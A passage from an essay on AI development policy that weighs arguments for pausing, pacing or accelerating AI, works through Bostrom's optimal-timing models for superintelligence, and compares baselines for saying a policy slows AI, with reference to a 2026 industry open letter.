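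Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, reports that he doubts laboratory testing is enough, because it cannot fully show how AI will affect jobs, schools or public debate. On this view, a pause is justified only if people would learn about the harms while it lasted. But in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, also from 2024, Gans expects AI's unintended consequences to be difficult to reverse, and recommends small experiments instead of a pause. Guerreiro and colleagues favour a similar approach, in which a regulator either approves a system at once or orders a limited trial and uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it.

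People cannot learn by trial and error from a disaster that nobody survives. For lesser harms, trial and error may work better when new generations of AI arrive less often.

The possibility of permanent mistakes is a reason to take small steps and watch the results, but it doesn't favour today's speed. Even if that speed stays constant, AI keeps advancing, and each month may bring a system that nobody can uninvent.

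### Side effects of intervening

A slowdown might reduce the danger from AI and still leave the world worse off because of what governments did to achieve it. Carlsmith is most concerned about international agreements. Countries could just agree to stop, but he thinks a good agreement should probably also allow safety research, and allow more capable systems once they are safe enough. An international body that decided what to allow might need access to each country's algorithms, and could put control over AI in very few hands.

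Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued against a pause in 2023, estimated a 30 to 40 percent chance of tyranny if governments managed to enforce a global pause. She put the risk that a pause is meant to reduce, an existential catastrophe from a technical failure to align AI with human values, at only 1 to 2 percent.

People who reject her conclusion usually think the risk from AI is higher or that enforcement could be milder. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons through inspections and diplomacy, without a world government. AI may be harder to inspect than uranium, especially as algorithms improve, but advanced chips come from a few suppliers, which gives governments something to control.

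A pause could also help less careful rivals, including the authoritarian states that worry Amodei. Lifland thinks this is a reason to make a pause conditional. He wants AI research to stop as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and the two countries to then negotiate. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research, but as slowly as it could without losing.

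His plan would use up some of the American lead, so someone who thinks the lead is only a few weeks has good reason to reject the plan. But acceleration has similar side effects. Public money for the largest companies could also concentrate power, and a faster American programme might persuade China to hurry.

These objections concern how the speed of AI progress would be changed. A worldwide chip shortage would slow AI without giving any committee new powers, and it might not favour careless companies over careful ones. If Ruth would welcome such a shortage, she thinks slower progress would be better and only distrusts the people who would have to bring it about. Carlsmith takes these dangers seriously, but he still wants society to build the ability to slow AI down in case it is needed.

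### Saving a pause for later

Suppose a careful company is six months ahead of a careless one and can't persuade everyone to stop. It can still pause for up to six months before the careless company overtakes it. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) argues that the company should take this pause at the last possible moment before superintelligence.

A pause may achieve more if it comes later, because AI systems on the verge of superintelligence could help with safety research. If today's AI doubles the speed of that research, a six-month pause now produces a year's worth. If later systems make it ten times as fast, the same pause produces five years' worth. A company that stops today may therefore waste its only chance to pause. Alexander supports a global pause if governments can agree on one. He objects to the view that a company must stop alone, with no plan for what to do if its rivals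 carry on.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company could pause temporarily and resume if nobody followed. Its staff could work on safety and products during the pause. A company with a six-month lead that gave its rivals one month to respond would still be five months ahead. Irving adds that getting a company to promise to pause if others do isn't necessarily easier than getting it to pause, because it would later have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals.

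Waiting could also lose the opportunity to pause altogether. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, thinks that waiting until AI matches human abilities, as some people want to, would make pausing even harder than it is now. By then, more businesses may depend on AI and governments may see it as essential to their armies.

There may not be much time to wait. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests early 2028 as a median date for superintelligence if nobody slows AI down. He considers scenarios in which AI rapidly improves itself and the leading company fails to make it safe. He thinks that avoiding catastrophe in a substantial share of them would require a pause or an aggressive slowdown within the next 6 to 12 months.

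Someone who wants to keep a pause available therefore has to prepare for one. Governments need ways to check that companies have stopped, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* want governments to start building them now. Acceleration would leave less time for that work. This gives Ruth a reason to oppose acceleration as well as an immediate pause.

Ruth still wouldn't be defending a speed of 100. Alexander's backup plan works best if careful companies are as far ahead as possible, so perhaps they should speed up now and stop later. If her answer is "not yet", she should be able to say what she is waiting for, such as a certain level of capability, a treaty that inspectors can verify, or a sign that rivals are about to catch up. Without such a condition, she could keep saying "not yet" until it was too late.

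### The burden of proof

Belrose also argued that the burden of proof lies with people who want a moratorium, because governments don't pause most new technologies. She thought people should call for such heavy-handed action only if its benefits would clearly and significantly outweigh its drawbacks.

There is a good case for a presumption of this kind, since people have often feared inventions that turned out to be useful, and a ban takes away freedom immediately to prevent a harm that may never happen. Thompson doubts that anyone can foresee the future and trusts humanity to solve problems as they arise, and so rejects the case for slowing AI. A consistent supporter of the presumption could oppose subsidies too, since a government that spends other people's money on data centres should also have to justify doing so.

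A presumption can determine what a government should do without showing what would be best. A court acquits a defendant if the evidence leaves reasonable doubt, because most people think it is worse to punish an innocent person than to free a guilty one. A juror may vote to acquit and still think the defendant probably did it. Similarly, Ruth could believe a slower pace would probably be better and still oppose a ban because the evidence isn't strong enough to justify coercion.

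The presumption therefore doesn't answer the reversal test, which is about whether slower progress would have better consequences. If Ruth says that today's speed must be best until somebody proves otherwise, she assumes what the test is meant to examine. If she says that governments should leave people alone unless they have strong evidence, she may well be right, but then she is defending freedom from interference at any speed, since AI could double its pace next year without any government interfering.

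The comparison with other technologies is also open to dispute. Governments let people sell new phones without proving much in advance, but require evidence that new medicines are safe and effective before anyone can sell them. The 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause and for AI developers to follow protocols that made their systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", which puts the burden of proof on the companies. Belrose treats AI more like a phone, while the letter's supporters treat it more like a medicine. Neither side can settle the dispute by appealing to the burden of proof, because they disagree about which burden applies.

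One way to choose is to ask which mistake would be worse, as people do when they defend the presumption of innocence. For Grace, who worries far more about too little regulation than too much, this question favours caution. Barnett and Belrose would answer that a pause could also lead to disaster, through a global police state. Once they compare these dangers, they are arguing about consequences again, and the presumption no longer has much influence on their conclusions.

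### Defending a speed or opposing a policy

Ruth can find out which kind of reason she has by reconsidering the chip factory case. If the factory opens three months late, no official gains new powers and no legislature has a ban to extend. The delay is too short to cause a large overhang or an AI winter, and if it affects all companies equally, no careful company uses up its lead. If the news pleases Ruth, she has been objecting to policies.

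If she is sorry, and would be equally sorry to hear the factory was opening early, she needs an argument about the speed itself. She could say, for instance, that safety researchers need about six months to study each generation of AI. With five months they would miss serious faults, while a seventh month would reveal little more and delay cures. This argument would make today's speed a local optimum if new generations arrived every six months. The argument depends on facts about research and medicine that she could check, and on how she weighs accidents against delayed cures.

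People who object only to policies don't need to find such an optimum, but they should be willing to reconsider when the policy changes. Someone who fears a permanent ban could support a pause that ended after a year unless legislators voted to renew it. Someone worried about rivals might accept Lifland's conditional pause, and someone worried about an overhang could ask for limits on chip production as well as training. There may be no policy that satisfies all of them, since limits on chips would make an AI winter more likely. But if Ruth's only stated worry is that a pause might never end, and she also rejects one that ends automatically, that worry is probably not her main reason for opposing a pause.

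## Calculating the best time instead of testing intuitions

Ruth's argument that researchers need six months with each generation of AI would be more convincing if she could put numbers on the accidents avoided and the cures delayed. With good enough numbers, she could work out the best time for powerful AI to arrive and compare it with the time she expects. Bostrom (2026), who published the reversal test with Ord twenty years earlier, attempted a calculation of this kind in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

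He adopts a person-affecting view and asks when launching superintelligence would give people alive today the longest and best lives. He thinks no option is free of risk, since about 170,000 people already die every day without superintelligence. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. She might die in surgery, but her disease will kill her without the operation, and it might kill her while she waits for a better surgeon.

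His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people alive today live another 40 years on average. If a launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying in a given year is about 0.07 percent. At that rate, people live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, life expectancy is 1,400 × (1 − x), which is more than 40 if x is below about 97 percent.

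The result depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence could only raise the remaining 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent. The model also leaves out the option of waiting for a safer launch, and it counts a person's thousandth year as worth as much as her next one. Bostrom accepts that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. He says the model doesn't show that a 97 percent risk would be acceptable, and he goes on to more elaborate models.

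### When another year of waiting pays

In the next model, people can delay the launch while safety researchers reduce the risk. People die at a rate m0 before the launch, which is 1/40 a year, and at a rate m1 after a successful one, which is 1/1,400 a year. P is the chance that a launch would kill everyone, and it falls at a rate k. Suppose that P is 20 percent and k is 0.2 a year. (These two figures are illustrations, not estimates.)

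If people wait a year, P falls by roughly k × P, or 4 percentage points. For the average person, a 4-point better chance of living 1,400 years is worth 56 years. She also lives through the year of waiting, which brings the gain to 57 years. But she has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that had an 80 percent chance of giving her 1,400 years, so the expected loss is 28 years. Since 57 is more than 28, waiting a year is better for her.

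Dividing everything by 1,400 gives the general rule. Waiting pays as long as

kP > m0(1 − P) − m1.

As P falls, each further year of waiting removes less risk, and it gives up more expected benefit because the launch is more likely to succeed. The gain and loss from waiting are equal when P = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + k), which is 10.8 percent in this example. The risk falls to that level after about 3.1 years, which is therefore the best delay. If k were only 0.05, a year of waiting would gain about 15 years of life and lose 28, so it would be best to launch at once.

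The formula in Bostrom's appendix gives the same answers. His tables describe safety progress by how much the risk falls in a year, so a k of 0.2 corresponds to 18 percent and a k of 0.05 to just under 5 percent. For an initial risk of 20 percent, the best delay is zero when the risk falls by 1 percent a year, 8.1 months when it falls by 10 percent, and 2.6 years when it falls by 50 percent. The longest delays, such as 3.1 years at 18 percent, come at intermediate rates, because waiting achieves little when progress is slow, and researchers finish most of the work early when it is fast.

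For a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of 14.3 years, but the model's formula gives 31.4. A reader found the error after programming the model for an online discussion of the paper.

The rule also shows what Ruth would have to believe to reject both an earlier and a later launch. Suppose AI's present course leads to a launch in 2031 and k is 0.2. If P will be 10.8 percent in 2031, that date is a local optimum. At 15 percent, a later launch would be better, and at 5 percent, an earlier one would be. Today's course is therefore best only if P happens to be 10.8 percent, while people who favour a change don't need such a coincidence. With the same k, anyone who puts the risk at 2 percent should want to launch at once, and anyone who puts it at 95 percent should want to wait about 11 years.

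Launching slightly too early or too late does little harm, however. In the 20 percent example, launching after 3.1 years gives the average person 1,159 more years, and launching a year earlier or later reduces that by only about 3 years. Ruth could fairly say that speeds of 95 and 105 are hardly worth arguing about, but then she could no longer call either one a serious mistake.

The model's death rate is too high for short delays. The model assumes that people have 40 years left on average and the same chance of dying every year, which means 2.5 percent of them die each year. The real figure is about 0.8 percent (170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, among eight billion people), because most people alive today are young and will die much later. At that rate, a year's delay loses the average person about 9 years instead of 28. Waiting would then be worthwhile at first even when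 k is 0.05, since it gains 15 years. This undermines the advice to launch at once, but it doesn't justify waiting indefinitely, because the death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged.

The best launch date depends on values as much as on death rates. For a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, Bostrom's basic model recommends an immediate launch. If people care less about later years, at a discount rate of 3 percent, the best delay is 29.1 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, an immediate launch is best again. If, further, extra years are worth somewhat less to people who already have many, the best delay is 4.4 years. Anyone who uses the model to defend a date therefore has to defend these assumptions too.

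### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The calculations so far assume that the risk falls at a constant rate. Bostrom, like Alexander, expects safety research to speed up once researchers can test a system capable of becoming superintelligent, then slow again after the easier problems are solved. In one scenario, such a system is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. The risk then falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for about four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the following five years and 2 percent after that.

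If the initial risk is 20 percent, the best plan in this scenario is to pause for 9.4 months once the system exists. But if people could also shorten the first five years, they should build the system as soon as they can and then pause for 1.3 years. In the extreme case where they could build it immediately, they would launch 3.7 years earlier than if they had neither hurried nor paused. Bostrom summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that a captain can cross open water quickly but should slow down near the dock.

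According to this advice, no single speed is best throughout. If today's speed is 100, the best speed might be 150 for several years, then zero for 16 months. Ruth's preference for 100 throughout would be too slow at first and too fast at the end. The reversal test still works if we apply it to each stage separately.

Even the length of the pause may depend on what happens during it. Bostrom also models safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. Testing raises the average delay from 1.3 years to 3.2 in one scenario and lowers it from 6.3 to 4.2 in another. So someone could have a well-reasoned plan without being able to name a launch date.

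Hurrying is much less attractive if the pause might not happen. In the five-year scenario, building the system immediately and then pausing for 1.3 years lowers the risk from 20 percent to about 10.5 percent. Without the pause, the risk stays at 20 percent. Waiting five years for ordinary safety research, with no pause afterward, would lower it to 15.5 percent. Bostrom admits that the leading company is currently only a few months ahead, which may be too short for the pause he recommends.

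Waiting until the last possible moment to pause AI development may also be too late. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares earlier and later pauses in a model where safety knowledge goes out of date as AI improves. For example, half of what researchers know might still apply after AI has advanced by one unit of capability, and a quarter after two. This favours a late pause, but waiting leaves people unprotected against dangers that arise earlier. In one case, a pause at a stage called the Automated Coder lowers the probability of catastrophe by 60 percentage points, to 15 percent, and later pauses do no better.

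Bostrom doubts that anyone can simply choose the date. He lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If governments pause too early and gain nothing, they may refuse to pause again when it would help. If they ignore calls for a pause and no disaster follows, people may stop listening to the researchers who warned them. He prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its own lead, partly because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. Given these complications, he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

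### Whose lives and wishes count

Many people's life expectancies differ widely from the average. Suppose again that the risk is 20 percent and k is 0.2. Someone who expects to live another 10 years has a death rate of 1/10 a year, and under the rule she should prefer to launch now. Someone who expects to live another 60 years should prefer to wait five years. Ruth's dying patients and their grandchildren may therefore want different launch dates even if they agree on all the facts.

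Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off people would usually favour an earlier launch of superintelligence, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and often less time to wait. He also considers the opposing view that people who reach about 70 have had a full life and gain little from more years. If that were right, the interests of the young would count for more and the best launch date would be much later. He rejects this view because he thinks old age is unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

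This argument depends on poor people receiving the treatments. In the models, everyone who survives gets the same long life. Suppose instead that only a tenth of people get 1,400 years and the rest still get 40. The average after a successful launch would be 176 years, and under the simplest model a risk of up to 77 percent would be acceptable. But nine people in ten would be accepting that risk for no extra years. Some could end up worse off than if they had died. One reader feared that powerful people would use a well-controlled superintelligence to dominate everyone else permanently, a possibility the models don't include.

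An average can also be the same for a shared risk and a certain loss. Bostrom notes that P could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies in a launch. A launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the others 1,400 years would then score the same as one with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. The first would horrify most people. Bostrom has replied that people may object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had an equal chance. This is a good reason to treat the two launches differently, but his formula doesn't include it.

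Other critics say that Bostrom counts the years people live but ignores what they want. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He said that the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of human extinction, which he had put aside and might never write. But people alive today can want humanity to outlive them, and an account of what is good for existing people could include that wish.

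Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes a similar objection and adds that Bostrom does not discuss consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he expects most people to reject even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom does not seem to have answered him directly. When Kulveit complained that the surgery comparison gave the patient no say, Bostrom answered that the patient would make the final decision and that an analysis could help her. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't explain how eight billion people would make a single decision together.

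Häggström also accuses Bostrom of making a striking case for haste while leaving himself able to say, if anyone objects, that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis now and leaving the one about future generations for later. Bostrom told other critics that he does not hold the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. He had already written several papers that were just as one-sided in favour of future people. But he doesn't always include this qualification. For example, he calls risky surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, although superintelligence could prevent other people's descendants from being born and a failed operation would not.

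### The same delay on an impersonal view

On an impersonal view, people who might be born in the future also count, which greatly changes the value of a delay. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom was already considering whether to accelerate or hold back superintelligence. In *Astronomical Waste*, published the same year, he considered how many people could live if humanity spread across the galaxies. Every second of delay means that an enormous number of them never exist. But because galaxies last for billions of years, even a very long delay loses only a tiny part of that future, while extinction loses all of it. He concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

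A timing rule for this view has to replace people's death rate with the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. Bostrom describes a 2021 model by Binder that compares this background danger with the risk of launching superintelligence. If the background danger is h a year, waiting improves humanity's chance of survival as long as kP > h(1 − P). Suppose h is 0.1 percent and P is again 20 percent. The best delay is then about 46 years when k is 0.05 and about 18 years when k is 0.2, compared with zero and 3.1 years under the person-affecting rule.

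Many people would take a position between these two. The reader who found the mistake in Bostrom's table also calculated how long people could wait if they gave up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay for existing people alone is about 8 months, and they can expect 1,120 more years. If they accepted 1,008 years instead, they could wait 11 years. The delay can be so much longer because life expectancy changes slowly near its peak.

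Bostrom defends his narrower focus by observing that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in thousands of years. Another participant replied that governments do plan for future generations, for instance when they store nuclear waste, and that almost any politician would consider the end of humanity a catastrophe even if everyone now alive lived out a happy life. Both are probably right about how governments behave. A government can care less about future people than about present ones and still care enough about them to accept a delay of several years.

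In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord asks whether faster progress would also bring forward the end of humanity. Suppose that life improves every year until humanity dies out in the year 3000. If progress gets a year ahead and the date of extinction stays fixed, every later year is better than it would have been. But if extinction also moves forward to 2999, people go through the same stages sooner and gain no extra time at the end. Ord argues that the long-term case for faster progress depends on which of these is closer to the truth, and that we know very little about it. He suggests either finding out more or trying to advance some kinds of progress relative to others. For AI, that could mean speeding up safety research without changing the pace of everything else.

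## Three baselines for saying that a policy slows AI

Leaving the pace of AI unchanged could mean keeping it at today's rate or not intervening when the rate is about to rise. These two kinds of status quo differ whenever AI is speeding up, just as they differ in Bostrom and Ord's story of the poisoned water supply. A policy that allows only part of the expected rise is then a slowdown compared with not intervening, but a speed-up compared with today's rate.

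Suppose AI advances by 1 unit this year and would advance by 4 next year, because AI systems are taking over more of the research. The government then caps next year's progress at 2 units. On the *current-pace baseline*, we compare the capped year with another year at today's rate, so AI speeds up from 1 to 2. On the *no-development baseline*, we compare it with a world in which AI advances no further, so people gain 2 units of progress. On the *counterfactual-trajectory baseline*, we compare it with what would happen without the cap, so AI slows from 4 to 2.

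Now suppose each unit of progress leads to treatments that save 10,000 lives, and also adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe.

| Baseline | Progress without the cap, on this baseline | What the cap seems to be | Lives | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current pace | 1 unit | A speed-up of 1 unit | 10,000 saved | Up 0.1 points |
| No development | 0 units | A benefit of 2 units | 20,000 saved | Up 0.2 points |
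| Counterfactual trajectory | 4 units | A slowdown of 2 units | 20,000 lost | Down 0.2 points |

In every row, AI advances by 2 units next year and the same people live and die. But one politician can correctly calculate that the cap saves 20,000 lives, and another that it causes 20,000 deaths, because they use different baselines.

In each row, the cap has one good effect and one bad one. A supporter who says that the cap saves 20,000 lives and makes a catastrophe less likely is combining the good effects from two different rows, and an opponent who says that it leads to 20,000 more deaths and makes a catastrophe more likely is combining the bad effects.

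Someone who only has to choose between policies doesn't need to choose a baseline. Compared with a cap of 2, a cap of 3 saves 10,000 more lives and adds 0.1 points of risk, whichever baseline she starts from. Baselines matter when people say that a policy harms someone or slows AI down.

The choice of baseline also changes why Ruth would oppose the cap. If she wants AI to keep to today's pace, she would find the cap too loose, because it allows 2 units instead of 1. If she wants AI's course left alone, she would find it too strict, because it prevents 4.

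### A slowdown to a faster pace

People disagreed in much this way about *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of AI companies. It appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. About 10 percent of Anthropic's staff and about 3 percent of OpenAI's had signed by that evening, according to a count that Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

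*Pacing the Frontier* warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then accelerate until people can no longer understand or control the results. It says competition discourages each company and country from acting alone to "slow that acceleration". It asks for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" but doesn't ask for a particular speed. Progress can still get faster when its acceleration is slowed. If a policy causes the rate of progress to rise from 1 unit a year to 2 instead of 4, AI accelerates less but still advances faster than before.

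Much of the coverage left out this distinction. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI development. In November, economics writer Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still explained "pace the frontier" as deliberately slowing or pausing AI progress.

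By contrast, Dean Ball, who signed the letter and works at OpenAI, wrote that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to "a rate of progress that is still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*, 2026). If a pollster asked him whether AI should advance faster than it does now, more slowly or at the same pace, he would have to answer "faster", even though he wants it slower on the counterfactual-trajectory baseline.

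Mowshowitz thinks that most signatories want AI to go at least as fast as the letter's opponents do. The opponents expect much less from AI, so what they call fast is slower than what the signatories fear. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000, at least not without a way to turn it off.

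Forecasts from some of the letter's supporters involve jumps almost that large. The policy writer Samuel Hammond expects that once companies have fully automated AI research, AI will improve at least as much every 24 hours as it did between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6. Jumps of that size had been taking three to six months. Under a rule that allowed one a month, AI would advance three to six times as fast as before, but only about one-thirtieth as fast as Hammond expects.

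In his September essay, Amodei calls for slowing down, then adds that "progress will still seem fast". Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, suggest that with enough preparation people might manage the risks of automated research while AI advances faster than it does today. But Ball spoke only for the signatories he knew, and Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote when he signed that the world might urgently need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

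Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, and that opponents therefore accuse supporters of wanting things they don't want. He distinguishes limits on resources such as computing power, safety standards that companies must meet before going further, and direct limits on speed. A limit on resources can look like a cut and still permit growth. Suppose a company uses 60 of its 100 computers for research, and a law restricts research to 40 percent of the total. If the company doubles its stock to 200 computers, it can use 80 for research, 20 more than before the law.

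### Worse off than otherwise

On the account of harm that most philosophers start from, an event harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. A doctor who halves the speed of an incurable disease has helped her patient, because the patient would have been sicker without treatment. If we instead compared the patient with how she was before, we would miss this benefit, since she is sicker in December than she was in January.

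This account favours the counterfactual-trajectory baseline. Suppose one of Ruth's patients has five years to live, and a cure for her cancer needs 12 more units of AI progress. Without a cap, AI would progress at 4 units a year and the cure would arrive in three years. With a cap of 2 units a year, it would arrive in six, too late for her. A politician could truthfully tell her that the capped pace is double today's, at which the cure would take 12 years, but she would still die because of the cap.

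But nobody can observe the 4. If AI would have advanced by only 1.5 units next year, a cap of 2 changes nothing. If it would have advanced by 10, the cap leads to 80,000 more deaths and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.8 percentage points. Once the rule is in force, nobody will find out which figure was right.

The forecasts do differ by this much. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) gives a sceptic's case against AI soon taking off by improving itself. Fist and Khan found conflicting evidence in the summer. Anthropic's figures suggested that its newest models were on a steeper trend, but an independent index from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August.

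By November the evidence for acceleration was stronger. Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it might soon meet its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it, judging from an investigation by her colleagues at the evaluation group METR. This evidence makes another year at the old pace unlikely, but we can't tell from it whether the right figure for next year is 2, 4 or 10.

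Forecasters can still estimate a policy's effect if they accept a wide margin of error. Lifland estimates the effect of a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model in AI research. He assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. In his model, the full automation of AI research would come about two months later than it would without the rule, and the automation of nearly all office work about three and a half to five months later. He stresses that both figures are medians of very wide ranges. A patient who blamed the rule for two months of her wait would be relying on his model.

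What happens without a policy also depends on which other policies take its place. Leicht expects US politicians to try to slow AI at some point, and he thinks they will use a blunt method, such as shutting down a company or two, if nobody has prepared a clever one. Fist and Khan have a similar worry, and mention a recent proposal to ban AI data centres, which would slow research and also keep AI from being useful elsewhere.

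Suppose that AI advances by 2 units with the cap. Without it, there is a 30 percent chance that Congress panics next year and bans all AI progress, and a 70 percent chance that AI advances by 4 units. Expected progress without the cap is then 2.8 units, so the cap slows AI by 0.8 units. If the chance of a ban is 60 percent, expected progress without the cap falls to 1.6 units, and the cap speeds AI up by 0.4 units. Leicht suggests that pacing could be a decent policy for accelerationists, since it might spare the industry a harsher crackdown.

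How much a cap on American companies slows AI worldwide also depends on whether it slows Chinese companies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect that it would, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. If so, the cap would delay a cure more than it would if China's progress were independent, but it would also reduce the risk more.

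Rivals cause a deeper problem for the account of harm itself. Imagine that a company releases a system that kills 1,000 people, when a competitor was about to release an equally dangerous one that would have killed the same people the next day. The victims lost only a day of life compared with what would otherwise have happened, but the company clearly did them grave harm. Philosophers call this the problem of preemption, and it is one reason some of them reject or revise the account.

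This matters in a race, where every company can say that someone else would have built the same thing. Amodei writes that Anthropic's founders believed they could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Comparing the world with and without Anthropic is the right way to decide whether founding it was a good idea, but it is less suitable for deciding who is responsible if one of the company's models injures someone.

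### Keeping to today's pace

The current pace has the advantage that people can measure it, at least roughly, without a forecast. It is also relevant to whether they can cope. Leicht observes that legislation becomes difficult when passing a bill takes longer than a generation of models. If a committee already struggles to regulate AI advancing at 1 unit a year, a cap of 2 will make its job harder, even if AI would have advanced faster without the cap.

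Unlike a room held at one temperature, AI that advances by a steady 1 unit a year still changes every year. If AI would otherwise advance faster each year, holding it to 1 unit a year takes increasingly strong laws. They have to prevent 3 units of progress in a year when AI would have advanced by 4, and 9 in a year when it would have advanced by 10.

It may not be clear what counts as the same pace. Fist and Khan cite METR's finding that the length of the software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person, doubles about every seven months. Suppose AI can manage 8-hour tasks today, 16-hour tasks in seven months and 32-hour tasks in 14 months. The pace is constant if measured in doublings, but it doubles if measured in hours gained, from 8 in the first seven months to 16 in the next. A law to keep AI at its current pace would have to specify which measure it used,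 and after a few years the two versions would permit very different systems.

The current pace also changes over time. In its first year, the cap of 2 looks like a speed-up. A year later, 2 is the current pace, so the same cap seems to change nothing. If the government then lowered the cap to 1.5, newspapers would report a slowdown, although AI would be advancing faster than before there was any cap.

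Anthropic's safety policy avoids this by comparing present progress with a fixed period in the past. According to Cotra, the threshold for dramatic acceleration is twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to AI research. Because the period is fixed, the baseline doesn't rise as people get used to a faster pace. However, the company uses the past rate to decide when to examine the danger more closely, which doesn't imply that AI would have kept to that rate or should have.

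### Stopping where we are

The no-development baseline seems to require no forecast of AI. It also matches a policy that some people want, a permanent halt to AI development. But people may mistake a world without further AI advances for the safe option, or for the present continued forever.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* rejects the comparison some opponents of AI make between building it and playing Russian roulette. A person who declines to play walks away unharmed, so the comparison implies that not building AI carries no risk. Bostrom denies that humanity is choosing between "a risk-free baseline and a risky AI venture". Without superintelligence, the ordinary deaths that his timing models count would continue, and he thinks the world would also face a growing danger from other powerful technologies.

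*Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a short post that builds on an idea from Lewis Anslow, makes the related point that freezing a technology doesn't freeze the society around it. Where campaigners against nuclear power delayed nuclear plants, they unintentionally increased the use of coal, because demand for energy kept growing. If AI stopped advancing today, people would still find new uses for existing systems, and disinformation and the automation of many jobs would continue.

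The nuclear example is better as a warning than as a parallel. Countries that did without nuclear power needed another source of energy, and coal was available. It is harder to say what would replace more advanced AI, or whether the replacement would be as harmful as coal. The post says that people have to weigh one set of risks against another and could still reasonably choose to "shut it all down", so it doesn't conclude that stopping is worse than going on. Bostrom's point has the same limit. He shows that a world without superintelligence has dangers, but someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 95 percent could agree and still prefer those dangers.

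The table's second row should therefore include everything else that would happen in a world without further AI progress. Suppose the chance of a terrible pandemic next year is 0.3 percent without further AI progress, and 2 units of progress would reduce it to 0.2 percent. Compared with no development, the cap still adds 0.2 percentage points of risk from AI, but it also removes 0.1 points of risk from disease. The net increase is 0.1 points, assuming the two disasters would be about equally bad.

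Even with those dangers included, a baseline of no development is a poor guide to what the cap does, because nobody expects AI to stand still next year if Congress rejects the rule. A minister who credited the cap with the 20,000 lives saved in the second row would be taking credit for the benefits of the AI development that the cap still allows.

### What people are entitled to

The three baselines describe what is happening, would happen or could happen. Sometimes we instead compare a person's situation with what she is owed. Philosophers have studied this kind of baseline most closely when distinguishing threats from offers. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if she refuses, and an offer is a proposal to make her better off if she accepts, so we need a baseline to tell them apart.

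Kiener's *Coercion* traces the modern discussion to a 1969 article by Robert Nozick, who distinguished what would normally happen from what morality requires. The two standards usually agree. A robber who demands money at gunpoint threatens his victim by either standard, because people aren't normally shot for keeping their money and it would be wrong to shoot them for it.

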